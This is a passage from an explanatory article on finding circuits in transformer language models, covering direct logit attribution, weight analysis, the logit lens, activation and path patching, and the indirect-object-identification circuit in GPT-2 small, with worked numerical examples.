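# Finding Circuits in Transformers by Direct Attribution and Weight Analysis

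## How a transformer builds its output, and what a circuit is

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the calculations inside a neural network produce its behaviour. Its practitioners often compare it to reconstructing a program's source code from the compiled file. Much of the work is looking for circuits, the parts of a network that each carry out one behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. In language models, the network is nearly always a transformer.

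The usual way to find a circuit is to change something inside the model, run it again and see whether the output changes. Two other methods leave the model as it is. Direct attribution splits an output word's score into the amounts that the model's parts add to it. Weight analysis multiplies the model's weight matrices together to see what a part could read and pass on, regardless of the input text. Both methods work because a transformer keeps its intermediate results as a running total that every part adds to.

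### From a token to a score

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every token in its vocabulary by how likely it is to come next. Nearly all current language models are decoder-only transformers, in which each position in the text has its own vector of numbers and information can pass only from earlier positions to later ones. For example, given the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", the model should give "Paris" the highest score at the last position.

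The embedding matrix $W_E$ has one column for each token in the vocabulary, and the column for "in" is the starting vector, $x^0$. The number of entries in this vector is the model's width, which ranges from a few hundred in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Older models add a second vector to $x^0$ to mark the token's position. Current models mostly put position into the attention calculation instead, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods.

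The vector then goes through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96), each made up of an attention layer and an MLP layer. An attention layer contains several heads. At position $i$ a head computes a query $W_Q x_i$, and for each position $j$ up to and including $i$ it computes a key $W_K x_j$ and a value $W_V x_j$. The dot product of the query with each key, divided by the square root of the head's dimension, gives a raw score, and the softmax function turns these scores into positive weights $A_{ij}$ that add up to one. The head averages the values with those weights and multiplies the result by an output matrix:

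$$h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V x_j$$

A head "attends" from $i$ to $j$ when $A_{ij}$ is large. Only heads move information between positions, so any information about the Eiffel Tower at the last position came through a head. Where a head attends depends on $W_Q$ and $W_K$ (its QK circuit), and what information it moves depends on $W_V$ and $W_O$ (its OV circuit).

An MLP layer works on each position separately:

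$$m = W_{\text{out}}\, \phi(W_{\text{in}} x)$$

Here $\phi$ is a non-linear activation function, and each entry of $\phi(W_{\text{in}}x)$ is the activation of one neuron. Each neuron has a row of $W_{\text{in}}$, which determines what it responds to, and a column of $W_{\text{out}}$, which determines what it adds when it fires. Many current models use a gated version, in which a second projection of the input multiplies the activations.

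After the last layer comes a normalisation step. In its commoner modern form, RMSNorm, it divides the vector by its root-mean-square size and rescales each entry by a learned constant:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(x) = G\,\frac{x}{s(x)}, \qquad s(x) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\textstyle\sum_k x_k^2}$$

The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean and adds a learned bias. Transformers usually apply the same kind of normalization to the input of every attention and MLP layer, though interpretability papers often omit it from their equations.

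Last, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the normalised vector into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary:

$$\text{logits} = W_U x$$

The logit of "Paris" is the dot product of $x$ with the "Paris" row of $W_U$. A final softmax converts logits into probabilities. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a single logit means little by itself. Researchers therefore often use a logit difference, such as the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", which equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities.

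In the formula, $x$ is a column vector. Some authors, including Zhang and colleagues, use row vectors and write $xW_U$, which reverses the order of every matrix product.

### Why the final vector is a sum

No layer replaces the vector it receives. An attention layer adds its output to the vector, and so does an MLP layer. Substituting each step into the next, all the way up a model of $L$ layers, gives

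$$x^{\text{final}} = x^0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big(\sum_{h} h^{l,h} + m^{l}\Big)$$

with one term for the embedding, one for every head in every layer and one for every MLP layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and all layers communicate through it. Anything that adds to the stream is a component. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write the same sum without $x^0$, but the embedding contributes to the logits like any other component and needs its term.

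The separate term for each head takes a little justifying, because textbooks and code usually treat an attention layer as one unit. They stack the averaged values $r^1, \dots, r^H$ of all the heads into one long vector and multiply it by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues cut that matrix into blocks of columns, one block per head:

$$\big[\,W_O^{1}\;\cdots\;W_O^{H}\,\big]\begin{bmatrix} r^{1}\\ \vdots \\ r^{H}\end{bmatrix} = \sum_{h} W_O^{h}\, r^{h}$$

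In a model of width 768 with twelve heads of 64 dimensions, the 768-by-768 matrix splits into twelve blocks of 768 by 64. Stacking the blocks gives the same result as using them separately, but runs faster. Heads in the same layer all read the same stream at the same moment, so none can use another's output.

Components read from the stream and write to it linearly. An attention head reads through $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ and writes through $W_O$; an MLP layer reads through $W_{\text{in}}$ and writes through $W_{\text{out}}$. What one component writes stays in the stream until another writes its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of such deletion in neurons whose input and output weights point in nearly opposite directions. Because reading and writing are linear, we could rotate the whole space, rotate every matrix that touches it to match, and the model would behave identically (normalisation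 aside). There is therefore little point in asking what a single entry of the stream, such as the 300th, stands for.

The non-linear parts are the softmax inside attention, the activation function in the MLP layers, and normalisation. The softmax and normalisation can be handled by running the model once, recording the attention weights $A_{ij}$ and the normalisation factor $s(x)$, and treating them as constants. Each head's output is then linear in the stream, and each logit is a sum over components. The activation function is harder to handle. The 2021 framework left MLP layers out of nearly all its analysis and called this a major weakness.

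Some new models no longer use the plain sum. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, argue that adding every layer's output at full weight makes the stream grow with depth and dilutes each layer's share, and they replace the fixed sum with a weighted one whose weights depend on the input. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a released model with 284 billion parameters, carries four streams side by side. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, write its update as

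$$X_{l+1} = H^{\text{res}}_l X_l + (H^{\text{post}}_l)^{\top} F(H^{\text{pre}}_l X_l)$$

where $X_l$ holds the four streams as rows, $F$ is an attention or MLP layer, and the three $H$ matrices mix, write and read. For a single input the damage to direct attribution is small: once a forward pass has supplied the weights, the final state is still a weighted sum of what the components wrote. Weight analysis has more to lose, since those weights change with the text. In the DeepSeek model, at least, the mixing between streams hardly does. When Zhao and colleagues fixed each mixing matrix in the first half of the network at its average, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by only 0.2%. Removing the mixing there altogether raised it by 41%.

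### Circuits, features and superposition

The word "circuit" comes from work on image classifiers. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defined a circuit as a subgraph of a network, made up of neurons, or combinations of neurons, and the weights that connect them between adjacent layers. In one example, a neuron detects cars using earlier neurons that detect windows and wheels. It responds to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom.

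Transformers need a slightly different graph. Its nodes are components, most often attention heads and whole MLP layers. An edge runs from one node to any later node that can read its output, and because outputs stay in the residual stream, edges can skip layers. A circuit is a sparse subgraph responsible for a given behaviour. Calling a subgraph responsible is a causal claim, and much of the disagreement between methods is about what evidence is needed to support it.

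The choice of node also affects how stable and task-specific a circuit is. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks from five models, once with heads and MLP layers as nodes (234 to 1,188 per model) and once with single neurons (229,376 to 350,208). With one of the two scoring methods, the components that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up a median of 88.6% of each example's circuit when the nodes were heads and MLP layers, but only 3.9% when they were neurons. The circuits of heads and MLP layers were hardly specific to the task, however. Setting a task's own circuit to zero lowered accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than zeroing other tasks' circuits. The neuron circuits were far more specific. A claim to have found "the circuit" for a task is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the type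 of node.

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as a curve in an image or a reference to a famous person. Most researchers assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, but nobody has a fully satisfactory definition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three without firmly adopting any. Superposition is the storage of more features than there are dimensions, along directions that are nearly at right angles, so that one active feature looks like faint activity in others. The paper demonstrated this in tiny networks trained on artificial data. A network with two dimensions for five features represented the two most important when features were often active, and more when they were rarely active. Superposition would explain why many neurons are polysemantic, like the one Olah and colleagues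 found that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. However, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that superposition is not necessarily the cause of every polysemantic neuron.

### Ablation, and the paths an effect can take

Ablating a component means replacing its output with something uninformative: zeros, an average over many inputs, or its output on a different prompt. The effect depends on how much of the model the experimenter allows to change in response, which McGrath and colleagues describe with terms from causal inference.

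In an example with three nodes, A is a head, B is a later MLP layer, and Y is the logit of "Paris". Arrows run from A to Y, from A to B, and from B to Y. A adds 3 to the logit and B adds 2, but B would add only 0.5 if A's output were removed.

- The total effect of ablating A is the change in Y when B is free to respond. Here Y drops from 5 to 0.5, a change of −4.5.
- The direct effect is the change along the arrow from A to Y alone, with B held at its original value: −3.
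- The indirect effect runs through B alone. Y still receives A's original 3, but B behaves as though A were gone: −1.5.

The last two add up to the first because Y is a plain sum. In a real model, they add up only approximately, because changing a component also changes the final normalisation. B does not have to move in the same direction as A. If B added more to make up for the loss, the total effect would be smaller than the direct one.

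A component can have a direct effect on the next-token logits only if it writes at the last position. Output written at an earlier position has to pass through at least one more attention head to get there. McGrath and colleagues show that if the output of a component at the last position is replaced with zeros while normalisation is held fixed, the direct effect equals the amount that direct logit attribution assigns to the component, apart from the sign.

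The size of a contribution doesn't have to match the effect of removing it. Javadov (2026) tested this in *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, using a small model with attention residuals, where the weight each layer gives to earlier outputs can be read directly. On a simple retrieval task, the MLP layers gave an average weight of 0.603 to the most recent block of outputs and 0.228 to the original embedding. Cutting off the recent block lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.25, while cutting off the embedding lowered it by 6.38. The embedding had the larger effect despite its lower weight, though this is only one small model on one artificial task.

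### What a component does and what it can do

Finding which components write towards an output on a given input takes a forward pass, one ordinary run of the model on the prompt, because a head's output depends on where it attends and a neuron's on whether it fires. The result is specific to that prompt, since a different sentence about Paris may use different heads.

A component's weights alone determine what it can do on any input. The simplest case is the path from the embedding straight to the unembedding, which skips every layer. Its effect is the single matrix $W_U W_E$, with a row and a column for each token in the vocabulary, and it can only raise or lower a token's score based on the token just before it. In 2021 Elhage and colleagues observed that this path often helps with pairs such as "Barack" and "Obama", which no general rule of grammar predicts. Researchers can read these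 effects from the matrix without running the model, though with 50,000 tokens it has 2.5 billion entries. However, the weights may allow behavior that never occurs in real text, such as a head copying a token it never attends to there.

Researchers can intervene on a model by ablation or path patching (which swaps activations only along chosen routes) to learn what the output would have been if some component had behaved differently. The result can include how every later component responds to the change. You can't see that response in the record of a single run without intervention or in a product of weight matrices.

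## Splitting an output score into the contributions of components

Direct logit attribution (DLA) measures how much each component of a transformer adds to the score of a chosen output token on a given prompt. It needs only one forward pass, so researchers often start with it when they look for a circuit.

### One number per component

We can write the final residual stream at the last position as $x = \sum_c c$, with one vector $c$ for each component. If we also write out the final RMSNorm, the logit of token $t$ is

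$$\text{logit}_t = u_t^{\top} G\, \frac{x}{s(x)}$$

Here $u_t$ is the token's row of the unembedding matrix. The gain $G$ never changes after training, so we can fold it into that row by writing $\tilde u_t = G u_t$. DLA holds the scale $s(x)$ at the value that the model computed on this prompt, and the dot product then spreads over the sum:

$$\text{logit}_t = \sum_c \frac{\tilde u_t^{\top} c}{s(x)}$$

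The term for $c$ is its direct contribution. The terms add up exactly to the logit because the scale is the one the model used.

With LayerNorm, we also subtract the mean of each component's entries from its output. LayerNorm's learned bias adds a constant to the score that belongs to no component. We can count the biases inside each layer as part of that layer's contribution or collect them in one extra term.

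For a worked example, take the prompt "John and Mary went to the shops, John gave a bag to", where the right answer is "Mary". Suppose the model has a width of three and a gain of one, and the unembedding rows are (1, 0, 0) for "Mary" and (0, 1, 0) for "John". The direction "Mary minus John" is then (1, −1, 0). Four components write at the last position:

| Component | Output | Dot product with (1, −1, 0) | Contribution |
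|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| Head A | (4, 1, 0) | 3 | 1.00 |
| Head B | (3, 0, 0) | 3 | 1.00 |
| MLP | (−2, 0, 0) | −2 | −0.67 |
| Sum | (5, 1, 1) | 4 | 1.33 |

Dividing the dot products by the scale, $\sqrt{(25+1+1)/3} = 3$, gives the last column. The total logit difference is 1.33 in favor of "Mary", or odds of about 3.8 to 1. The two heads contribute equally to this difference, and the MLP layer reduces it.

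All the components need to share one scale. If we normalised each output separately, head B would get 1.73 and the MLP −1.73, even though head B wrote 1.5 times as much as the MLP.

### The choice of comparison

A logit difference cancels any amount that a component adds equally to every logit. It also cancels equal boosts to both names, such as those from a component that only promotes names over other words.

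When there is no obvious wrong answer, researchers can centre the logits instead. McGrath and colleagues subtract the average logit over the whole vocabulary from the token's logit, which in effect compares the token with an average token.

The comparison can change which component comes out on top. Give the toy model two more tokens, "the" with the row (0, 0, 1) and "her" with the row (0, 2, 0):

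| Score | Embedding | Head A | Head B | MLP | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" alone | 0 | 1.33 | 1.00 | −0.67 | 1.67 |
| "Mary" minus "John" | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.67 | 1.33 |
| "Mary" minus "the" | −0.33 | 1.33 | 1.00 | −0.67 | 1.33 |
| "Mary" minus "her" | 0 | 0.67 | 1.00 | −0.67 | 1.00 |

Head A contributes more than head B when the comparison token is "the", the same amount when it is "John", and less when it is "her". Each ranking is correct for its own comparison token, so calling a head "the most important" means little without naming that token. *Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py* (2026), a code listing from the interpretability library TransformerLens, warns that choosing the tokens is "both important and difficult" and suggests also looking at a component's effect on every token in the vocabulary.

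### What holding the scale fixed costs

The contributions add up exactly to the logit difference, but a component's contribution can differ from the drop caused by removing it. Without head B, the final stream in the toy model would be (2, 1, 1), and the scale would be 1.41 instead of 3. The logit difference would be 0.71, a drop of 0.63, although head B's contribution is 1. Without head A, the logit difference would be 1.22, a drop of only 0.11. Head A supplies most of the stream's length, so removing it makes the scale much smaller, and dividing by the smaller scale nearly makes up for the loss.

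A model of width three exaggerates this gap because each component is a large part of the stream, but the gap is still large in a real model. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) compared DLA with the exact direct effect for every attention head in GPT-2 Small, on 1,000 passages of 512 tokens. They computed the exact effect by subtracting a head's output from the final stream and recomputing the normalisation. The average error was 49% of the average effect, with a 95% confidence interval from 30% to 66%. They then fine-tuned a version of the model with a constant in place of the scale in every LayerNorm, and its error was zero, as the algebra requires. They measured only the correct token's logit, so the error for logit differences may be larger or smaller.

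Part of the trouble comes from components that write along the direction the stream already has. They make the stream longer, and normalisation then undoes the lengthening, but DLA still credits them. *READ* (2026), a study of a video classifier, puts a size on this: the part of the output direction that lay along the stream was 32–44% of the whole. Its remedy is to credit each layer with the change in the normalised logit as the layer's output joins the stream. If $r$ is the stream before the layer, $m$ is the layer's output and $g$ is the logit after normalisation, the credit is

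$$\int_0^1 \nabla g(r + \tau m)^{\top} m \, d\tau = g(r+m) - g(r)$$

A single gradient taken at the final state would not work because the layers change the stream too much. The median layer in the classifier moved the stream by 23.8% of its length, and the first by 97%.

Here are the three ways of counting for the toy model, with head A in an earlier layer than head B:

| Component | Scale held at 3 (DLA) | Drop when removed, scale recomputed | Change when added in order |
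|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0 | −0.03 | 0 |
| Head A | 1.00 | 0.11 | 1.22 |
| Head B | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.23 |
| MLP | −0.67 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Sum | 1.33 | 0.59 | 1.33 |

The removal figures don't add up to the logit difference. The figures in the last column do, but they depend on the order. If head B came first, it would get 1.64 and head A would get −0.19. All the components together set the scale, so there is no neutral way to divide its effect among them. DLA at least divides every component by the same number, which preserves the ratios between the amounts they wrote towards the answer, but small differences between components mean little.

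### The logit lens

The running totals of that table's last column, from the top, are 0, 1.22, 1.46 and 1.33. An older technique, the logit lens, gives these same values. It applies the final normalisation and the unembedding to the residual stream partway through the model, skipping the remaining layers. *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020) introduced it on the 48-layer version of GPT-2. The earliest layers mostly gave nonsense or shallow guesses, such as words of the right part of speech. By the middle layers the guess was often good, and later layers refined it.

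The lens showed some answers only in the last few layers, such as the second "plasma" in a text that contained "when people say plasma" twice. An answer's rank also need not improve at every layer. TransformerLens' developers give the example of a tiny model completing "Why did the chicken cross the". The word "road" ranked 4,442nd in the vocabulary at the start, 78th after six layers, 387th after seven and 6th at the end.

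The logit lens applies the unembedding to the whole residual stream at a given layer, while DLA applies it to the output of one component. In TransformerLens, the logit lens also recomputes the normalisation scale for each intermediate state, whereas DLA uses the final scale throughout. If the logit lens used the final scale too, the difference between its scores before and after a layer would be exactly that layer's DLA.

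The logit lens assumes that a direction has the same meaning in the middle of the model as at the end. nostalgebraist offered two reasons why this might roughly hold: each layer only adds to its input, and training tends to produce many small changes rather than a few large ones. But nothing guarantees it, and it fails in some models. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21, according to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023). The tuned lens corrects for this by learning a linear map and offset for each layer that bring the reading as close as possible to the model's final output.

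The Jacobian lens, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), gets its map from derivatives. For each layer $\ell$, it averages the effect of a small change in the stream on the final stream, at the same position and at all later ones, over a thousand prompts. With that average as $J_\ell$, the reading for an intermediate state $h_\ell$ is

$$\text{softmax}\big(W_U\, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

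Even so, readings in roughly the first third of the model remained noisy.

These corrections estimate what later layers will typically do with a vector. DLA makes no such estimate, so the logit lens's poor readings at early layers do not make DLA's arithmetic wrong. An early head's contribution is still a term in the final sum. But that term may be a poor guide to the head's function if the head affects the output mainly through later layers.

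### Source tokens, neurons and features

A head's output is a weighted sum over the positions it attends to, so its contribution splits further. At the last position $i$, the part that comes from position $j$ is

$$\frac{A_{ij}\; \tilde u_t^{\top} W_O W_V x_j}{s(x)}$$

where $x_j$ is the vector the head read at $j$, after that layer's own normalisation. In the toy model, suppose head A gives "Mary" an attention weight of 0.8 and "John" 0.2, and that $W_O W_V x_j$ is (5, 0, 0) for "Mary" and (0, 5, 0) for "John". The weighted sum is (4, 1, 0), as before. Reading "Mary" contributes 1.33 to the logit difference and reading "John" contributes −0.33, which together make 1.

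Splitting the output score shows why attention weights alone are a poor guide to what a head contributes. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) gives the example of a question whose answer is "Yuki", where the relevant passage mentions the Eiffel Tower. One head puts a weight of 0.30 on "Eiffel Tower" but adds nothing to the logit for "Yuki". Another head puts a weight of only 0.08 there but adds 1.3 to that logit.

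The formula can be used to find heads that retrieve information from long texts. Each head's score is its contribution from the relevant passage minus its contribution from the rest of the text, scaled to the same length. Disabling the 50 top-scoring heads in Qwen3-8B, by replacing their queries with an average, reduced overlap with the correct answers from 0.401 to zero. Disabling the top 50 heads from an earlier test, which selects heads that attend to the same token the model outputs, reduced it to 0.292.

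Some of that advantage came from comparing the passage with the rest of the text, since the same comparison using attention weights alone reduced the overlap to 0.148. Taking into account what a head writes improved the selection in three of the six models and made little difference in two. In Gemma-3-27B, disabling 20 or 50 heads did more damage when the researchers chose them by attention weights.

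The terms can also be combined into larger groups. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) sums them over spans of the prompt to compare how much two input sources contribute to the next token.

An MLP layer splits by neuron. Neuron $n$ writes its activation $a_n$ times a fixed vector $w_n$, its column of $W_{\text{out}}$, and so contributes

$$\frac{a_n\, (\tilde u_t^{\top} w_n)}{s(x)}$$

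The dot product in brackets depends only on the weights, while the activation and the scale also depend on the prompt. If the toy model's MLP has one neuron writing (2, 0, 0) and another writing (−4, 0, 0), their contributions are 0.67 and −1.33. These add up to −0.67, so the layer's total doesn't show that the first neuron favours "Mary".

*Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) gives a real example of such offsetting. It splits the output direction into features using a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild vectors from a few directions out of a large set. For a prompt ending "The appropriate next action is to", ordinary DLA gave the final layer a contribution of just +0.7. Features for verifying and checking added +3.5 in that layer, but features for "assume" and similar verbs, along with some others, cancelled most of this. A contribution near zero therefore doesn't show that a layer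 is doing nothing.

Splitting by position can credit "Mary" with information from other tokens, because earlier heads have moved that information into the vector at "Mary" by the middle of the model. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) presents ALTI-Logit, a variant of DLA that tries to trace contributions back to the original input tokens. It estimates how much of each position's vector comes from each position in the layer below, multiplies these shares through the layers, and divides the logit contributions accordingly. In the paper's illustration, two positions contribute 10 and 4 logits. The word "upon" makes up half of the first vector and a quarter of the second, so it gets 5 + 1 = 6 logits.

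For "A report about the Impressionists has", the method correctly identified "report" as the reason GPT-2 Small preferred "has" to "have". Across tests of grammar and of identifying the right name, both ALTI-Logit and the simpler split by position agreed with the words that determine the answer better than gradients or deleting words from the input did. ALTI-Logit did best when the deciding word was far away. These tests measure agreement with the words a linguist would point to, which may not be the words the model used. The shares are also crude, because a token could supply a quarter of a vector and still account for everything in it that points towards the answer. The method also doesn't trace the MLP layers' own contributions back to any input token.

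Another variant, known as logit prisms, splits a head's contribution by earlier component instead. The vector a head reads at position $j$ is a sum of what earlier components wrote there, so we can divide the head's contribution among them if we hold the attention weights and the normalisation scale at the head's layer fixed. With the toy prompt, this could show whether head A's contribution came from the original embedding of "Mary" or from something an earlier MLP layer had added. Some methods repeat this step layer by layer, back to the input.

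### Reward models

Nothing in the derivation requires the output to be a word. A reward model, which developers use to train chatbots on human preferences, reads a prompt and a response and gives the response a single score. In place of the unembedding it has one vector, $w_r$, and a bias. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, writes the score as

$$r = w_r^{\top} x^{\text{final}} + b_r$$

with the final normalisation absorbed into $w_r$, and splits it by component as before. The scale still varies from one response to another, so each response needs its own value from its own forward pass.

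The natural comparison is between a response that people preferred and one they rejected, since there is no comparison token to choose. Some reward models have more than one direction. ArmoRM scores 19 qualities and weights them differently for each prompt. By default, Nadaf's software only approximates this weighting, using the average of the 19 directions.

The logit lens can also be applied to output scores. In the Skywork model, the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses reached half its final size about 90% of the way through the layers. In ArmoRM, this happened 64–78% of the way through, depending on the quality tested, and varied widely between pairs of responses. In both models, replacing the components with large contributions did not reliably change the score the most.

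### What a direct contribution leaves out

DLA measures only direct effects, so it gives no credit to a component that just prepares information for later ones. Suppose an early head detects that "John" has already appeared twice, and head A uses this to attend to "Mary" instead. DLA may assign the early head a contribution of zero and give all the credit to head A, even though the model would give the wrong answer without the early head.

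DLA also takes the attention weights as given. It can show that head A added 1.33 by reading "Mary", but not why the query at the last position matched the key at "Mary" better than the key at "John". The match depends on what earlier components wrote into the query and the keys, which the sum doesn't show.

Later layers can amplify a head's output, cancel it or turn it into something else. Gema and colleagues note that a linear correction such as the tuned lens can capture some of these changes, but not an MLP layer's non-linear step. When they applied the correction to Gemma-3-27B, two heads in layer 11 that the plain method had missed joined the top-scoring group. A head whose output points towards the answer only after an MLP layer has processed it would score low with or without the correction.

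Some neurons act through the LayerNorm scale, which DLA holds fixed. Confidence neurons, in the last MLP layer, write large vectors that move all the logits by about the same amount. They contribute almost nothing to any logit difference, but they increase the norm of the residual stream, so LayerNorm shrinks the effect of everything else and the model becomes less certain. Baroni and colleagues tested the three strongest in GPT-2 Medium by replacing each one's activation with its average. Prediction error rose in the original model but did not change in the version without LayerNorm.

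## Finding circuits by intervention

Direct attribution leaves out a component's indirect effects. To measure those, researchers intervene on the model.

### Activation patching

Activation patching copies an activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another. The two prompts should differ only in the respect under study. To find where a model recalls the location of a landmark, for example, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, pair "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in". If the Colosseum prompt is the clean one and the Louvre prompt the corrupted one, the experiment has four steps:

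1. Run the model on the clean prompt and record the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris".
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and save the output of every component.
3. Run it on the clean prompt again, but overwrite the output of one component with its saved value. Everything after that component recalculates as usual.
4. Record the change in the logit difference.

Writing $L$ for the logit difference and $c$ for the component, the result is

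$$I(c) = L\big(x_{\text{clean}} \mid c \leftarrow c(x_{\text{corr}})\big) - L(x_{\text{clean}})$$

Patching a component measures its total effect, because the outputs of later components can change in response. Each component needs its own patched run, so testing all 144 heads and 12 MLP layers of GPT-2 small takes 156 runs for every pair of prompts.

Noising patches corrupted activations into a clean run and shows whether a component is necessary for the behaviour. Denoising patches a clean activation into a corrupted run and shows whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. The two methods can find different components. Suppose component C needs correct input from both A and B. Corrupting any of the three breaks the behaviour, so noising finds them all. Restoring only A or only B doesn't bring the behaviour back, so denoising finds only C. If C needs correct input from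 just one of A and B, restoring any of the three is enough, so denoising finds them all. Noising then finds only C, because corrupting A or B alone leaves the other working.

Sufficiency in this sense is a fairly weak property. A late component's clean output depends on the clean outputs of everything before it, so restoring it can bring back the answer regardless of which components computed that answer. In the extreme case, copying in the whole final residual stream at the last position always restores the answer.

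The results also depend on the corrupted prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them can find components that handle the person's identity, but not components that recognise that the answer should be a country, because those do the same thing on both prompts. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) say that the corrupted input largely defines the task.

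Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference to probability as a measure because components add to logits. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. But the logit difference can be misleading in denoising. The corrupted run strongly favours the wrong answer, so a patch that only damages the model may lower that answer's logit and look like a partial recovery.

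### Path patching and the IOI circuit

Activation patching measures a component's effect over all routes, while path patching restricts the change to chosen routes. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used path patching to find the circuit behind indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. Across 100,000 such prompts, the logit of the right name exceeded that of the repeated name by 3.56 on average and was the higher of the two 99.3% of the time.

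For the comparison run, the researchers used "ABC prompts", which keep the sentence but use three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". These prompts preserve the grammar and the positions of the names, but no name repeats, so the prompt doesn't determine an answer.

Path patching measures how a sending head $h$ affects a receiver, such as another head's query, in four forward passes:

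1. Run the model on the ABC prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the original prompt and save its activations.
3. Run it on the original prompt with $h$ set to its ABC value and every other head frozen at its original value. Record what the receiver now gets.
4. Run it on the original prompt once more, giving the receiver the recorded value and letting everything after it respond.

Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards. When the final residual stream was the receiver, patching only a few heads had a large effect. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer, then head, both counted from zero) greatly reduced the logit difference, so these heads normally raise it in favour of the right answer. Patching 10.7 and 11.10 greatly increased it, so these heads normally lower it. Wang and colleagues called the first three heads name movers, because they attend to "Mary"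 with an average weight of 0.59 and their OV circuits copy whatever name they attend to. They called the other two negative name movers.

DLA would not give exactly the same figures for these heads, even though both methods measure a "direct" effect. In step 3 the other heads are frozen, but the MLP layers and the normalisation recalculate. If $h'$ is the head's output on the ABC prompt, the final stream becomes

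$$x' = x + (h' - h) + \sum_l (m'_l - m_l)$$

where the sum runs over the MLP layers after the head. With $\tilde u$ as the direction "Mary minus John", the measured effect is $\tilde u^{\top}x'/s(x') - \tilde u^{\top}x/s(x)$, whereas the head's DLA is $\tilde u^{\top}h/s(x)$ (leaving out LayerNorm's subtraction of the mean). Head 9.9's "direct" path therefore includes anything that MLP layers 9, 10 and 11 do with its output, which DLA excludes. Path patching also compares the head's output with its ABC value instead of with zero, so it ignores anything the head writes on both prompts.

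The researchers next asked why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John". "Mary" comes early in the sentence, before "John" is repeated, so the key at that position was unlikely to hold much information about the answer. They therefore made the name movers' queries the receiver. Heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 had the largest effects. Patching all four increased the name movers' attention to the first "John" and decreased their attention to "Mary". These heads normally suppress attention to the subject of the sentence, so the researchers called them S-inhibition heads.

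To find out what the S-inhibition heads write, Wang and colleagues patched in their outputs from prompts with other names or with the names in a different order. The heads turned out to carry two signals, one for which name to avoid and one for which position to avoid. A simple sum describes the results well:

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\, S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\, S_{\text{tok}}$$

Each $S$ is 1 for the original signal and −1 for a reversed one, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 0 when the name is random. The average error was 7% of the original logit difference. Position matters more than the name, since reversing only the position signal made the model prefer "John".

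The S-inhibition heads attend mostly to the second "John", so the position of the first one must have reached that token through earlier heads. Patching into their values and keys led to heads that detect the repetition, and patching into the keys of some of those led to two heads that attend to the previous token. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes:

| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
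| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and mark the repetition |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Mark the repetition by attending to the token after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry the mark to the last position and turn the name movers away from "John" |
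| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over much of the copying when the name movers are ablated |

DLA could have found the name movers, but not the duplicate token heads, which write at the second "John" and so act only indirectly.

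### Testing the circuit

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit by ablating everything outside it, which for them meant replacing each head's output with its average over ABC prompts. They left the MLP layers alone. Write $M$ for the whole model, $C$ for the circuit and $F$ for the average logit difference that either one produces. They set three criteria:

- Faithfulness: $F(C)$ should be close to $F(M)$. The circuit scored 3.10 against the model's 3.56, or 87%.
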